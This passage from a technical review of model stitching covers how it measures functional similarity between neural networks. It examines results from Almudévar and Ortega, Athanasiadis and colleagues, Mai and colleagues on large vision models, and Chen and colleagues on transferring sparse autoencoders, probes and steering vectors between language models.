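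$$P = \inf_s \mathrm{CE}(h_2 \circ s, Z_1) - \mathrm{CE}(h_2, Z_2).$$

Almudévar and Ortega prove that the receiver's activations add exactly $\max(0, P)$ of usable information about the label to what the sender's activations already provide. This follows almost immediately from the choice of $\mathcal V$, so it is better understood as an exact interpretation of the penalty than as a discovery about networks. A perfect join means that the sender supplies all the information about the label that these later layers could have used from the receiver's own activations. It doesn't show what other information the activations contain, or which part of the image the label information came from. For example, that information could come from a colour that always accompanies the digit 3.

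Almudévar and Ortega also state a stronger result for unrestricted connectors and a receiver whose later layers make the best possible predictions. According to this, $Z_1$ joins perfectly if and only if

$$I(Y; Z_2 \mid Z_1) = 0,$$

so that someone who has seen the sender's activations would learn nothing more about the label from the receiver's. The "only if" half goes too far when the networks make mistakes. Suppose two networks each identify a yes-or-no label correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Either can take the other's place without any penalty. But when their answers agree, the answer is right 98.8% of the time, so each has information that the other lacks. The proof shows that the sender leaves no more uncertainty about the label than the receiver does, and then treats this as having the same information. The difference disappears if both networks always identify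 the label, which is nearly true for MNIST.

### Joins in both directions

A perfect join shows only that one side has the information the other needs, so Almudévar and Ortega require joins in both directions before calling two sets of activations functionally similar. For example, a connector from a layer's input to its output always exists if its complexity is unlimited, since the layer itself is one. A connector from the output back to the input may not exist, because the layer can discard information.

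This is compatible with the finding that late layers join to early positions more easily than early layers join to late positions. Late layers discard much of the information about the input but keep the label. Early layers also contain the label, but in a form that an affine connector cannot extract.

Almudévar and Ortega score each pair of layers by the lower of its two relative accuracies. This is stricter than averaging the two directions, because a good join in one direction cannot make up for a poor one in the other. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, some convolutional and some fully connected. Many pairs had similar accuracy in both directions, but a substantial number differed widely.

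Requiring two networks to join successfully in both directions does not detect the colour shortcut, because the Colour and Digit networks did so in Smith and colleagues' Correlated test.

### Coarse and fine tasks

Almudévar and Ortega also prove a consequence that is more useful to experimenters choosing a task. Suppose $Y$ is a detailed label, such as a breed, and $Y' = g(Y)$ is a coarser one computed from it, such as "dog". If two sets of activations are functionally similar for $Y$, they are also functionally similar for $Y'$. In outline, similarity for $Y$ means that both give the same probability for every breed, so adding up the probabilities of the dog breeds gives the same probability of "dog". For restricted connectors, the predictor family must also allow the final step from breed to animal.

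The reverse does not hold, because two networks may both classify an image as a dog while only one encodes the breed. A successful join on ten classes is therefore weak evidence. It can show at most 3.3 bits of shared information per image, while the activations may hold thousands of numbers. A hundred classes raise the limit to 6.6 bits, and a thousand to 10. More classes also leave the connector less freedom to move clusters independently.

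Almudévar and Ortega checked the effect on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 groups. They used the same frozen networks for the 100-class and 20-group tasks, training new final layers for the latter. Relative accuracy after stitching was consistently higher on the 20-group task, with rare exceptions where both scores were close to perfect. They attributed these exceptions to noise in training the connectors.

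The most fine-grained task is to recover the whole input. Two sets of activations that are similar for that task contain the same information about the image, so they are also similar for any label that can be computed from the image. In the experiments, pairs of layers with nearly perfect linear reconstruction almost always joined well, but many pairs with poor reconstruction also joined well.

A task with more classes prevents a coarse cue, such as a green background, from being mistaken for full agreement, but it does not protect against a shortcut as fine-grained as the task itself. The noise in the ImageNet test had a separate cluster for each of the thousand classes, so it held all 10 bits needed to identify the class.

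### Matching every later layer

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, kept the affine connector but changed what it has to match. Functional latent alignment compares the joined network with the intact receiver not only at the seam, as direct matching does, but at later layers too:

$$\min_T \; \mathbb E_x \sum_{l=j}^{m-1} w_l \, \frac{\left\| g_{j \to l}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big) - g_{\le l}(x) \right\|}{\left\| g_{\le l}(x) \right\|}.$$

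Here $m$ is the number of layers in the receiver, and $g_{j \to l}$ is its layers from just after the seam up to layer $l$ (at $l = j$ it leaves its input unchanged). The weights $w_l$ add up to 1 and are normally equal. Dividing by the size of the receiver's own activations keeps layers with large activations from dominating the sum. The sum stops before the final classifier, so training the connector uses neither the labels nor the receiver's predictions.

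One of their tests bears directly on the cluster argument. They trained connectors on images from only some of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on all ten. If a connector only moves known clusters to convenient places, there is no reason to expect it to put new ones in the right place. All the methods got worse, but when the sender had been trained on a different task, functional latent alignment held up best, and connectors trained on labels or on the receiver's predictions overfitted more. With a sender trained on the same task, functional latent alignment did best only when the connector had seen a single class. Otherwise it did about as well as direct matching and prediction matching, and training on labels did worst.

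They also marked the images used to train the connector with shortcuts that neither network had seen before. Each class had its own small coloured square, or a patch of noise in a fixed place. Connectors trained on labels or predictions relied on these marks and lost accuracy on clean images. The two methods that match activations kept more of that accuracy, but they also used the marks in some joins between deep layers of networks trained on different tasks.

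Functional latent alignment cannot show that networks rely on different cues if colour and shape always go together in the connector's training images. Colour then identifies the class, so the connector can use it to produce activations typical of that class throughout the receiver, whichever layers are matched.

### Inputs that the sender cannot tell apart

Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore changed the images. The revised version of their paper, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, adds a second requirement to the usual one: if the sender represents two inputs the same way, the receiver should too.

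For every training image $x$, they construct another image $x'$ that gives nearly the same activations in the sender at the cut. They start from random pixels and adjust them over 200 steps to reduce

$$\frac{\left\| f_{\le i}(x') - f_{\le i}(x) \right\|}{\left\| f_{\le i}(x) \right\|}.$$

The connector then trains on the new images, with the receiver's own response to $x'$ as the target. The test uses ordinary images.

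To see why this helps, let $h$ be the joined network. Since the sender barely distinguishes $x$ from $x'$, $h(x)$ is close to $h(x')$. Training moves $h(x')$ towards $g(x')$, the receiver's response to the constructed image, and $h(x)$ should match $g(x)$ on the test. These conditions can all hold only if $g(x')$ is close to $g(x)$, so the receiver must also ignore the differences that the sender ignores.

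If a sender responds only to colour and the original image is a white 3 on red, the constructed image has to be red but need not contain a 3. A receiver that responds to shape will then give some other answer, so the connector can no longer learn to map red to 3. Training on labels would let it learn that mapping again, because the constructed image would still be labelled "3". In the experiments, the version trained on labels behaved much like ordinary stitching.

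They score the result by how closely the two networks' class probabilities agree:

$$\frac{g(x)^\top h(x)}{\max\left(g(x)^\top g(x),\; h(x)^\top h(x)\right)}.$$

Identical predictions score 1. If one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the score is 0.22.

For the colour-and-shape problem, Athanasiadis and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images instead of MNIST, with coloured pixels as the shortcut, and joined networks that relied on different information in the images. Ordinary stitching usually showed substantial agreement, even with functional latent alignment. Direct matching scores were often low at first but recovered in the deeper layers. With the constructed images, agreement fell much more sharply for pairs that relied on different cues. The new method also largely stopped connectors from using shortcuts that neither network had seen,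 although connectors still used some when matching the receiver's predictions.

Results also changed for robust networks, which are trained on adversarial examples (images with tiny alterations chosen to cause mistakes). In the 2025 experiments, the ordinary ResNet-18s classified about 94% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and none of the adversarial ones, while the robust ones classified about 85% and 41% correctly. When Athanasiadis and colleagues joined two ordinary networks and trained the connector on adversarial images and their labels, the joined network gained some resistance to attack that neither original had, but lost accuracy on clean images. The connector was evidently changing what the network did, which a measure of similarity should not do. Training the connector to match activations avoided this.

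Balogh and Jelasity had earlier found that robust and ordinary networks are functionally similar when judged by clean accuracy. With the constructed images, the two kinds of network were much less similar than ordinary stitching had suggested, and pairs of robust networks agreed most. This is plausible because robust training penalises a network for reacting to small changes in the pixels, so two networks trained that way should ignore more of the same things.

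Two networks could score low with this method and still agree on every natural image, because the constructed images may look nothing like photographs. Athanasiadis and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no ground truth for functional similarity to check the scores against. As a partial check, they joined networks to themselves using the original and constructed images. Direct matching came close to perfect agreement, which confirms that the sender produces almost identical activations for the two images at the cut. Matching the receiver's predictions worked better than functional latent alignment on a small vision transformer, but on a larger one the same method failed to join a network to itself, even though the identity map would have done so perfectly.

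## Joining large vision models trained on different data

Most of the stitched pairs so far were trained on the same or closely related images. Large vision models, which other systems use as ready-made sources of image features, differ much more because their developers use different image collections and objectives, and some add captions. Mai and colleagues tested whether stitching still works between four such models, all vision transformers with 24 layers.

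### The four models and the task

DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) learned from 142 million curated images and no text. During training, a student network learns to match a teacher network's response to a different view of the same image. DINOv3 (Siméoni and colleagues, 2025) follows the same approach on a larger scale, with an extra step that stops patch-level features from degrading during long training. CLIP learned from about 400 million pairs of images and captions, by placing each image near its own caption and away from the others. SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) also learned to match images with text, using a collection of 10 billion images. But the last fifth of its training added a student-teacher method like DINOv2's, so SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 differ less than one would expect from their data.

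The main test used fMoW, a collection of satellite photographs of 62 kinds of site, such as ports and airfields. Mai and colleagues used 14,260 images for training and 1,612 for testing. Linear classifiers on the models' frozen final features were 46.7% accurate for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP 2.

The usual connector was a small two-layer network with a ReLU between the layers, applied to each image patch separately. It is more powerful than the affine maps of earlier experiments. Both models divide an image into a 24 by 24 grid, so the patches line up without resizing.

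### Three targets for the connector

Mai and colleagues compared direct matching at the seam, task-loss matching, and a third method that they call final-feature matching. With $f$ as the sender, $g$ as the receiver and a cut after layer $n$ of both, it trains the connector to minimise

$$\mathbb E_x \left\| g_{>n}\big(T(f_{\le n}(x))\big) - g(x) \right\|^2.$$

Here $g(x)$ stands for the receiver's final features for every patch, before any classifier. Functional latent alignment, the method in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, also matches the layers in between, and neither method needs labels.

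The table gives accuracy on fMoW with DINOv2 as the sender and SigLIP 2 as the receiver. After either kind of matching, accuracy was measured with a linear classifier on the joined network's final features.

| Training of the connector | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching at the seam | 49.4% | 48.2% | 51.0% | 48.5% | 45.3% | 48.2% |
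| Matching final features | 51.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 51.0% | 55.7% | 54.7% |
| Task loss | 25.1% | 39.4% | 52.6% | 62.3% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| Final features, then task loss | 51.7% | 55.8% | 59.3% | 68.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |

At layer 2, training the connector on the task alone gave 25.1% accuracy, about half of what either model achieved by itself. Pre-training it on final features first raised this to 51.7%, slightly below SigLIP 2's own 53.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from the pre-training, which reached 51.4% before any training on labels. At layer 22, the task loss contributed much more, raising accuracy from 54.7% to 71.8%.

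Pre-training usually helped when SigLIP 2 was the sender, too. At layer 2 it raised accuracy from 38.7% to 53.8%, but at layer 6 it lowered accuracy from 56.7% to 53.8%, and at layer 18 it made no difference.

### Errors and gradients in frozen layers

Matching at the seam leaves a small error $\delta$ in the activations. Let $J_l$ be the matrix of derivatives of the receiver's layer $l$, which describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. The error in the final features is then roughly

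$$J_{24} \cdots J_{n+1}\, \delta.$$

If each layer increases the error by 20%, the error grows by a factor of 1.44 over the two layers that remain after a cut at layer 22, and by a factor of 55 over the 22 layers that remain after a cut at layer 2. The layers may shrink errors in other directions.

Final-feature matching measures the error after the frozen layers. In the experiments, it left about as little error at the seam as direct matching, but much less error in the final features when the cut came early. *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (2025) describes a similar build-up of error in language models after some of their weights have been removed, and calls it "reconstruction error explosion". It suggests removing fewer weights from the early layers.

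Task-loss training has to send information back through the same layers. If $\theta$ stands for the connector's weights and $\nabla \mathcal L$ for the gradient of the loss at the final features, the gradient that adjusts the connector is

$$\left(\frac{\partial T}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} J_{n+1}^\top \cdots J_{24}^\top \, \nabla \mathcal L.$$

Suppose every layer stretches some directions by 20% and shrinks others by 20%. Over 22 layers, gradients along the two kinds of direction would differ by a factor of about 7,500, so a learning rate that works for one would not work for the other. Over two layers, they would differ by a factor of only 2.25.

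This can't be the whole explanation, because final-feature matching works even though its gradients pass through the same 22 layers. Mai and colleagues also blame the random starting weights and the weak signal from the labels. With 62 possible labels, each image's label carries at most 6 bits, and that signal reaches the connector through a single vector that summarises the image. Final-feature matching provides a separate target vector for each of 576 patches. Overfitting to the small training set may also have contributed.

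### The same connector inside one model

The joined networks reached about 72% at layer 22, compared with 46.7% and 53.5% for the original models. Most of that difference comes from training the connector, a nonlinear module, on satellite images, rather than from joining the models. The original models had only a linear classifier.

To measure how much the connector itself contributed, Mai and colleagues inserted it at the same place in a single model and trained it in the same way. This self-stitch controls for the connector's capacity, whereas Balogh and Jelasity had stitched networks to themselves to check whether a similarity score was sensible. At layer 22, the self-stitch reached 69.9% with DINOv2 and 68.9% with SigLIP 2. The better joined network, with SigLIP 2 as the sender, reached 72.2%, which is 18.7 points above SigLIP 2's linear classifier. The DINOv2 self-stitch was already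 16.4 points above that classifier, so joining a second model added 2.3 points.

Those 2.3 points correspond to 37 test images. According to Mai and colleagues' prediction counts, the joined network corrected 163 of the self-stitched DINOv2's mistakes and made 126 new ones. If the two networks were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, ignoring variation between training runs. The gain is probably real on this dataset, but it is small.

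The control is a weaker baseline than it looks when the cut is early, because the trained connector itself reduces accuracy. A connector that passed the activations through unchanged would leave a model as accurate as its linear classifier, but at layer 6 the trained connector lowered DINOv2 from 46.7% to 41.5% and SigLIP 2 from 53.5% to 50.5%. The joined networks reached 55.8% and 53.8%, well above these controls but only 2.3 and 0.3 points above SigLIP 2 without a connector.

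At later cuts, the control does show that the gain doesn't come entirely from the connector's extra capacity or its training on the task. But it doesn't answer Smith and colleagues, who had joined networks that rely on unrelated information, although Mai and colleagues also present it as an answer to them. Smith and colleagues' digit classifier did slightly better with a sender trained only on plain colours than when joined to itself. Beating the self-stitch shows that the sender supplies something useful for the task, but this may be a shortcut. It also doesn't show how well the connector and the receiver would do with an untrained sender.

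### Other tasks and other pairs

Mai and colleagues repeated the comparison on three more tasks: identifying 106 species of moths and butterflies from the iNaturalist collection, identifying 102 aircraft models, and labeling every pixel of scenes from ADE20K. The ADE20K score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over categories.

| Task | Layer | DINOv2 self-stitch | SigLIP 2 self-stitch | DINOv2 to SigLIP 2 | SigLIP 2 to DINOv2 |
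|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMoW | 14 | 59.7 | 62.0 | 68.0 | 69.6 |
| fMoW | 22 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 72.2 |
| iNaturalist | 14 | 81.5 | 88.5 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| iNaturalist | 22 | 91.2 | 87.3 | 92.8 | 91.9 |
| Aircraft | 14 | 79.3 | 88.1 | 87.6 | 89.0 |
| Aircraft | 22 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 92.4 | 91.0 |
| ADE20K | 14 | 35.4 | 44.5 | 44.9 | 49.0 |
| ADE20K | 22 | 50.9 | 50.5 | 51.2 | 51.4 |

Fourteen of the sixteen joined networks beat both controls, and both exceptions are on aircraft. At layer 22, the better join in each row leads by 0.5 to 2.3 points. Some leads at layer 14 are much larger, but the self-stitches there are poor. On fMoW, for example, DINOv2's self-stitch at layer 22 reaches 69.9%, slightly more than the best join at layer 14.

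CLIP's results depended on whether it was the sender or the receiver. At layer 22 on fMoW, CLIP reached 60.7% with its own connector. As a sender to DINOv2 it reached 64.0%, well below DINOv2's self-stitch. As a receiver from DINOv2 it reached 71.9%, beating both controls. The highest fMoW score, 73.2%, came from joining SigLIP 2 to CLIP at layer 18. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weak sender discards details the receiver cannot recover, while even a weak receiver can use good ones. CLIP seems to lose those details late, since at layer 14 it worked well as a sender to both DINOv2 and SigLIP 2.

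### A shared trunk for multimodal models

A multimodal language model answers questions about pictures by passing features from a vision model to a language model. Some systems use two or more vision models, which multiplies the computation needed for each image. The VFM (vision foundation model) Stitch Tree runs the lower layers of one vision model only once, then passes their activations to that model's own upper layers and, through a connector, to the upper layers of the others.

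Such systems usually take their features from the 23rd of the 24 layers. Branching after layer 22 therefore adds one layer to the original 23, an increase of 4.3%, while branching after layer 14 adds nine, an increase of about 40%. These figures exclude the connector and the language model.

Mai and colleagues tried this with CLIP, DINOv2 and a language model with 3 billion weights. They used two benchmarks, VQAv2 and MME.

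| Score | CLIP alone | Branch after layer 22 | Branch after layer 14 | Both models in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, yes-or-no questions | 91.75 | 92.12 | 92.54 | 92.72 |
| VQAv2, number questions | 58.74 | 59.21 | 60.69 | 61.64 |
| VQAv2, other questions | 69.00 | 69.15 | 69.88 | 70.30 |
| MME, perception | 1418.5 | 1451.6 | 1474.4 | 1460.3 |
| MME, cognition | 277.1 | 305.7 | 301.8 | 311.8 |

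For each of the five scores, they divided the branched system's gain over CLIP alone by the gain from running both models in full, then averaged the ratios. On average, the branched system recovered 45% of the full gain with 4.3% extra resources, and 84% with about 40% extra. The 45% average is for a single extra layer, which recovered about 80% of the gain on the two MME scores but only 38%, 16% and 12% on the three kinds of VQAv2 question.

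The second model added between one and three points on VQAv2. In *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025) blanked out the features of individual vision models in several systems that combine them, and often found little loss. One system with four vision models did 3.5% better with only the best three. But in another, removing a single vision model lowered the score for reading text and charts by 93%.

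The potential saving grows with the number of models. With four models and a branch after layer 14, the system runs 50 layers instead of 92, a saving of 46%. Mai and colleagues give the saving as 54%, but that is the share of layers that still run.

### Similar features or complementary ones

If the connector turned the sender's activations into exactly what the receiver normally gets, the joined network would perform the same as the self-stitched receiver. A joined network that beats both parents therefore shows that the receiver can use the sender's activations, and that these contain something useful that the receiver's own early layers don't supply. It can't be evidence that the parents' features are the same.

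Two models are probably more compatible if a simple connector is enough to join them. From layer 6 onwards, a linear connector came within four points of the nonlinear one in both directions. With DINOv2 as the sender at layer 2, the linear connector reached only 26.1%, compared with 51.7% for the nonlinear one. The middle and late layers seem to be compatible up to a nearly linear map, at least for this task, while DINOv2's earliest layers are not. Mai and colleagues also tried a more flexible connector, a lightly retrained copy of one of the sender's layers, which can move information between patches, but it usually did worse. They suggest that some mismatch where the models join may help by letting the sender's extra information through, but they did not test this directly.

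Most of the gain on fMoW came from test images that exactly one of the two self-stitched models got right. At layer 22 there were 313 of these, and the network with SigLIP 2 as the sender got 194 (62%) right, somewhat more than the half expected from choosing between the two models at random. It also got 47 images right that both models had missed, but it missed 40 that both had got right, so these nearly cancel out. Always choosing the model that was right would have given an overall accuracy of about 79%.

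Mai and colleagues suppose that DINOv2 contributes perceptual structure and SigLIP 2 contributes meaning. Studies of the models' features give this some support. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) represented the final activations of DINOv2, the original SigLIP and an ImageNet classifier using one shared dictionary of 6,144 features, only a few of which are active at a time. Over a thousand features were active about equally often in all three models, and few belonged to just one. DINOv2's own features included converging perspective lines and depth cues, while SigLIP had its own features for text. Because a shared dictionary favours shared features, the method may understate the differences. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also describes CLIP's and DINOv2's features as complementary, and CLIP's as more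 abstract.

Two models trained only on images can also produce a gain of this size. DINOv3 joined to DINOv2 reached 72.0% at layer 22, 2.1 points above the better self-stitch. Almost any two trained networks may complement each other to some degree. *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* (2023) compared 466 pairs of image classifiers and found that each network correctly classified some images that its partner got wrong. The training method still seems to matter, since *Simplifying Knowledge Transfer in Pretrained Models* (2025) reports the largest improvements when networks trained in different ways learn from each other. Joining two DINOv2 models trained from different random starts would show how much of the gain depends on different data and objectives.

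## Mapping features between language models of different sizes

Developers often release a language model in several sizes, trained on mostly the same text. If the small and large versions learn the same features, researchers could find those features in the small model, which takes less compute, and transfer them to the large one. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fitting affine maps between the residual streams of three pairs of models.

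### Why text is a harder test than ten classes

GPT-2 predicts the next token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the correct token can carry up to 15.6 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for a ten-class label. As with image labels, a join that passes on only part of the information is less likely to work when the task requires finer distinctions. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, so an affine map can move at most 769 clusters independently, far fewer than the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

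The loss also depends on the probability the model gives to the correct token, not just on whether the model ranks that token first. Through attention, later positions use the activations from earlier ones. A connector that passed on only the best guess for the next token would therefore lose much of the information the receiver needs.

The average loss can be good even when features are missing, because losing a feature that matters in one sentence out of ten thousand hardly changes the average.

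### Two maps and four loss terms

Let $a$ be the small model's activations for a token at the chosen layer, and $b$ the large model's activations for the same token. Chen and colleagues train one map up and one map down:

$$T_\uparrow(a) = M_\uparrow a + c_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(b) = M_\downarrow b + c_\downarrow.$$

They train both together to minimise

$$\|T_\uparrow(a) - b\|^2 + \|T_\downarrow(b) - a\|^2 + \alpha\|T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(a)) - a\|^2 + \alpha\|T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(b)) - b\|^2,$$

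with each squared distance averaged over the components of the vector. The first two terms are direct matching. The other two push the maps to undo each other, and after trying several weights Chen and colleagues settled on $\alpha = 1$. Going up and back down can be lossless, but going down and back up can't be in general, because the small model has fewer dimensions.

Direct matching takes less compute than training on next-token prediction, which would require backpropagating through the later layers of both models. It also doesn't use the correct next token, so the maps can't learn the task from labels the way the connectors of Smith and colleagues could.

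The training text was 180,000 samples from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Chen and colleagues picked a layer in the small model and paired it with the layer of the large model that had the highest SVCCA score. Kornblith and colleagues had found SVCCA poor at identifying corresponding layers, but it suits this task because it measures how closely a linear map can relate two layers. This method paired layer 3 of Pythia-70M with layer 4 of Pythia-160M (two small research models), layer 6 of GPT-2 Small with layer 10 of GPT-2 Medium, and layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2 2B with layer 33 of Gemma-2 9B.

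### The losses as perplexities

The table gives the average loss on new text, with the perplexity in brackets. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Pair | Small model | Large model | Small to large | Large to small | Large, down and back up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 (37) | 3.14 (23) | 3.99 (54) | 4.21 (67) | 3.29 (27) |
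| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 (22) | 2.77 (16) | 3.08 (22) | 3.35 (29) | 2.81 (17) |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 (12) | 2.36 (11) | 3.28 (27) | 2.73 (15) | 2.66 (14) |

Chen and colleagues describe the results as "close to ground truth". They report the increases in loss as percentages of the receiver's loss, such as 11% for GPT-2 Small to Medium and 39% for Gemma-2 2B to 9B. These percentages make the damage look small because loss is the logarithm of perplexity. In joins from small to large, perplexity rose by a factor of about 1.4 for GPT-2, 2.3 for Pythia and 2.5 for Gemma, so the description is generous for GPT-2 and wrong for the other two. Joins from large to small did better for Gemma, where perplexity rose by a factor of 1.2.

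No joined network, in either direction, beat the small model on its own. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the result. This fits the GPT-2 results well, since the later layers of GPT-2 Medium did about as well with GPT-2 Small's activations as GPT-2 Small's own later layers. It doesn't fully explain the Gemma result, where the joined network had a perplexity of 27 and the small model 12, because the join lost information that the small model had been able to use.

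The round trip in the last column helps to locate the loss. Squeezing GPT-2 Medium's 1,024 dimensions into 768 and expanding them again adds only 0.04 to its loss, so the narrower stream accounts for little of the 0.31 added when GPT-2 Small is the sender. The rest presumably reflects things that GPT-2 Small hasn't computed by that layer, or doesn't represent in a form that this map can recover. For Gemma the round trip costs 0.30 of the 0.92. (A good round trip is not itself evidence of shared features, because none of the small model's layers take part in it.)

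All these results are far better than guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, which would give a loss of 10.8. An untrained sender would be a stricter baseline, because even random layers largely preserve which token is at each position, and a linear map could use that information to recover part of the receiver's activations.

### Moving a sparse autoencoder

A language model seems to represent many more features than it has dimensions, so individual neurons rarely have a single clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate the features. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from that list:

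$$s(x) = \sigma(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \mathrm{SAE}(x) = W_d\, s(x) + b_d.$$

Row $i$ of $W_e$ is the direction that detects feature $i$, and column $i$ of $W_d$ is the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ keeps the list sparse, for example by setting all but the 32 largest values to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error. A researcher can then look at the texts that activate a feature and work out what it represents. (A transcoder has a similar form but predicts a layer's output from its input.)

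To use the small model's SAE on the large model, Chen and colleagues map the large model's activations down, run the SAE and map the result back up. Because both maps are affine, the three steps combine into one:

$$T_\uparrow(\mathrm{SAE}(T_\downarrow(b))) = M_\uparrow W_d\,\sigma\big(W_e M_\downarrow b + W_e c_\downarrow + b_e\big) + M_\uparrow b_d + c_\uparrow.$$

This is again an SAE, now for the large model, with weights

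$$W_e' = W_e M_\downarrow, \quad b_e' = W_e c_\downarrow + b_e, \quad W_d' = M_\uparrow W_d, \quad b_d' = M_\uparrow b_d + c_\uparrow.$$

If the original SAE reconstructed its inputs perfectly, the new one would reproduce $b$ if and only if mapping $b$ down and back up reproduced it. This is one reason the training loss includes inversion terms.

The next table compares each original SAE with the transferred one before any further training. The last two columns show how much the language model's loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activations.

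| Pair | Variance missed, original | Variance missed, transferred | Added loss, original | Added loss, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 17% | 52% | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 | 11% | 39% | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2 | 21% | 42% | 0.50 | 0.85 |

An added loss of 0.96 multiplies perplexity by 2.6, and one of 2.16 multiplies it by nearly 9, so the transferred SAEs are poor substitutes for the activations they describe. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the small model's narrower residual stream, which limits how many dimensions the transferred SAE can cover. But for GPT-2, mapping activations into those dimensions and back added only 0.04 to the loss, so most of the error must arise because the small model's features describe the mapped activations badly.

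### What the transferred SAE saves

Transferred SAEs are more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, an SAE initialised with transferred weights reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than one trained from random weights. This figure includes the computation for training the maps, which is about 1% of that for a full SAE training run. The features also changed direction less during training than those of randomly initialised SAEs, which suggests that many began near a useful direction.

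The saving doesn't count the compute used to train the small model's SAE. Chen and colleagues estimate that training that SAE takes $8.2 \times 10^{16}$ arithmetic operations and that a full SAE training run on the larger model takes $1.2 \times 10^{17}$. Halving the larger run would therefore save less compute than training the small SAE uses. The method makes sense when the small SAE already exists or someone wants it anyway, as when a laboratory publishes SAEs for a whole family of models. The estimates assume stored activations, so they exclude the compute needed to run the language models.

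The advantage shrinks with longer training because the fitted error curves fall faster for SAEs trained from scratch. Features that never activate in the small SAE tend to stay inactive after the transfer.

### Probes and steering vectors

The same maps can also transfer a single direction, such as a steering vector or a linear probe, from the small model to the large one. A steering vector $v$ changes the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. Because it is a change in the activations, the constant $c_\uparrow$ cancels and the vector becomes $M_\uparrow v$ in the large model. A linear probe with weights $w$ predicts a property from the activations. It is applied to the large model's activations after they are mapped down, so its weights become $M_\downarrow^\top w$.

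For example, suppose the large model stores the small model's activations $(a_1, a_2)$ as $(2a_1, \tfrac12 a_2)$. A steering vector $(1, 1)$ for the small model becomes $(2, \tfrac12)$ in the large model. A probe that computes $a_1 + a_2$ needs the weights $(\tfrac12, 2)$ in the large model, to undo the doubling of $a_1$ and the halving of $a_2$.

Chen and colleagues tested probes on eight yes-or-no classification datasets with the Pythia pair. A probe trained on all of Pythia-70M's activations classified the mapped activations of Pythia-160M about as accurately as a probe trained directly on Pythia-160M. They also built probes from between 1 and 50 SAE features. Without retraining, these probes beat probes built from random features on most datasets but did poorly on programming code and language identification. Retraining the classifier on the same features nearly closed the gap, so the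 features still held the information but needed different classifier weights. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so classification is a much easier test than next-token prediction.

To test steering, they tried to make Gemma-2 answer in another language. They took parallel sentences from the European Parliament's proceedings and subtracted the average activation for English from the average for the other language, which gave them a steering direction. While the model answered 163 prompts, they set its activations along this direction to the level typical of the other language. They measured that level again in the receiving model, so the transfer still needed some text in the target language. The table shows the percentage of answers in the right language.

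| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Polish | 62 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

Chen and colleagues divided the success rate of each transferred vector by that of the receiving model's own vector and capped the result at 1. The ratios clustered near 0 and near 1, so a vector usually transferred either well or hardly at all. With vectors from the 2B model, the 9B model answered correctly more than half the time in six languages (German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Italian and Dutch) and at most 4% of the time in twelve others.

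The ratio is misleading when the receiver's own vector fails. French counts as a perfect transfer to the 9B model because that model's own vector worked only 9% of the time. Polish also scores about 1, although both vectors had a success rate of 1%, while Latvian scores 0 because both had a success rate of 0%. The results for the 2B model are easier to interpret because its own vectors worked at least moderately well for every language. Some languages also transferred almost fully to this model and others barely.

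Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText. The maps were fitted to that text and may have been inaccurate for rare languages, so the failures on a rare language such as Latvian are weak evidence that the two models represent it differently.

Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well, especially from small models to large ones. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, which were absent from the maps' training data. They write in the abstract of the conference version, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, that transferred probes and steering vectors "effectively recover ground truth performance". This holds for some of the probes and for a handful of languages.

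### Structural and semantic features

To compare structural and semantic features, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences five times, keeping the grammar and punctuation but changing the subject matter. They called a feature structural if it was active somewhere in every version, and semantic otherwise. For example, a feature for the last comma in a list would be structural, while one for food would be semantic. They measured how closely each feature's estimated effect on the next token in the large model tracked its effect in the small one.

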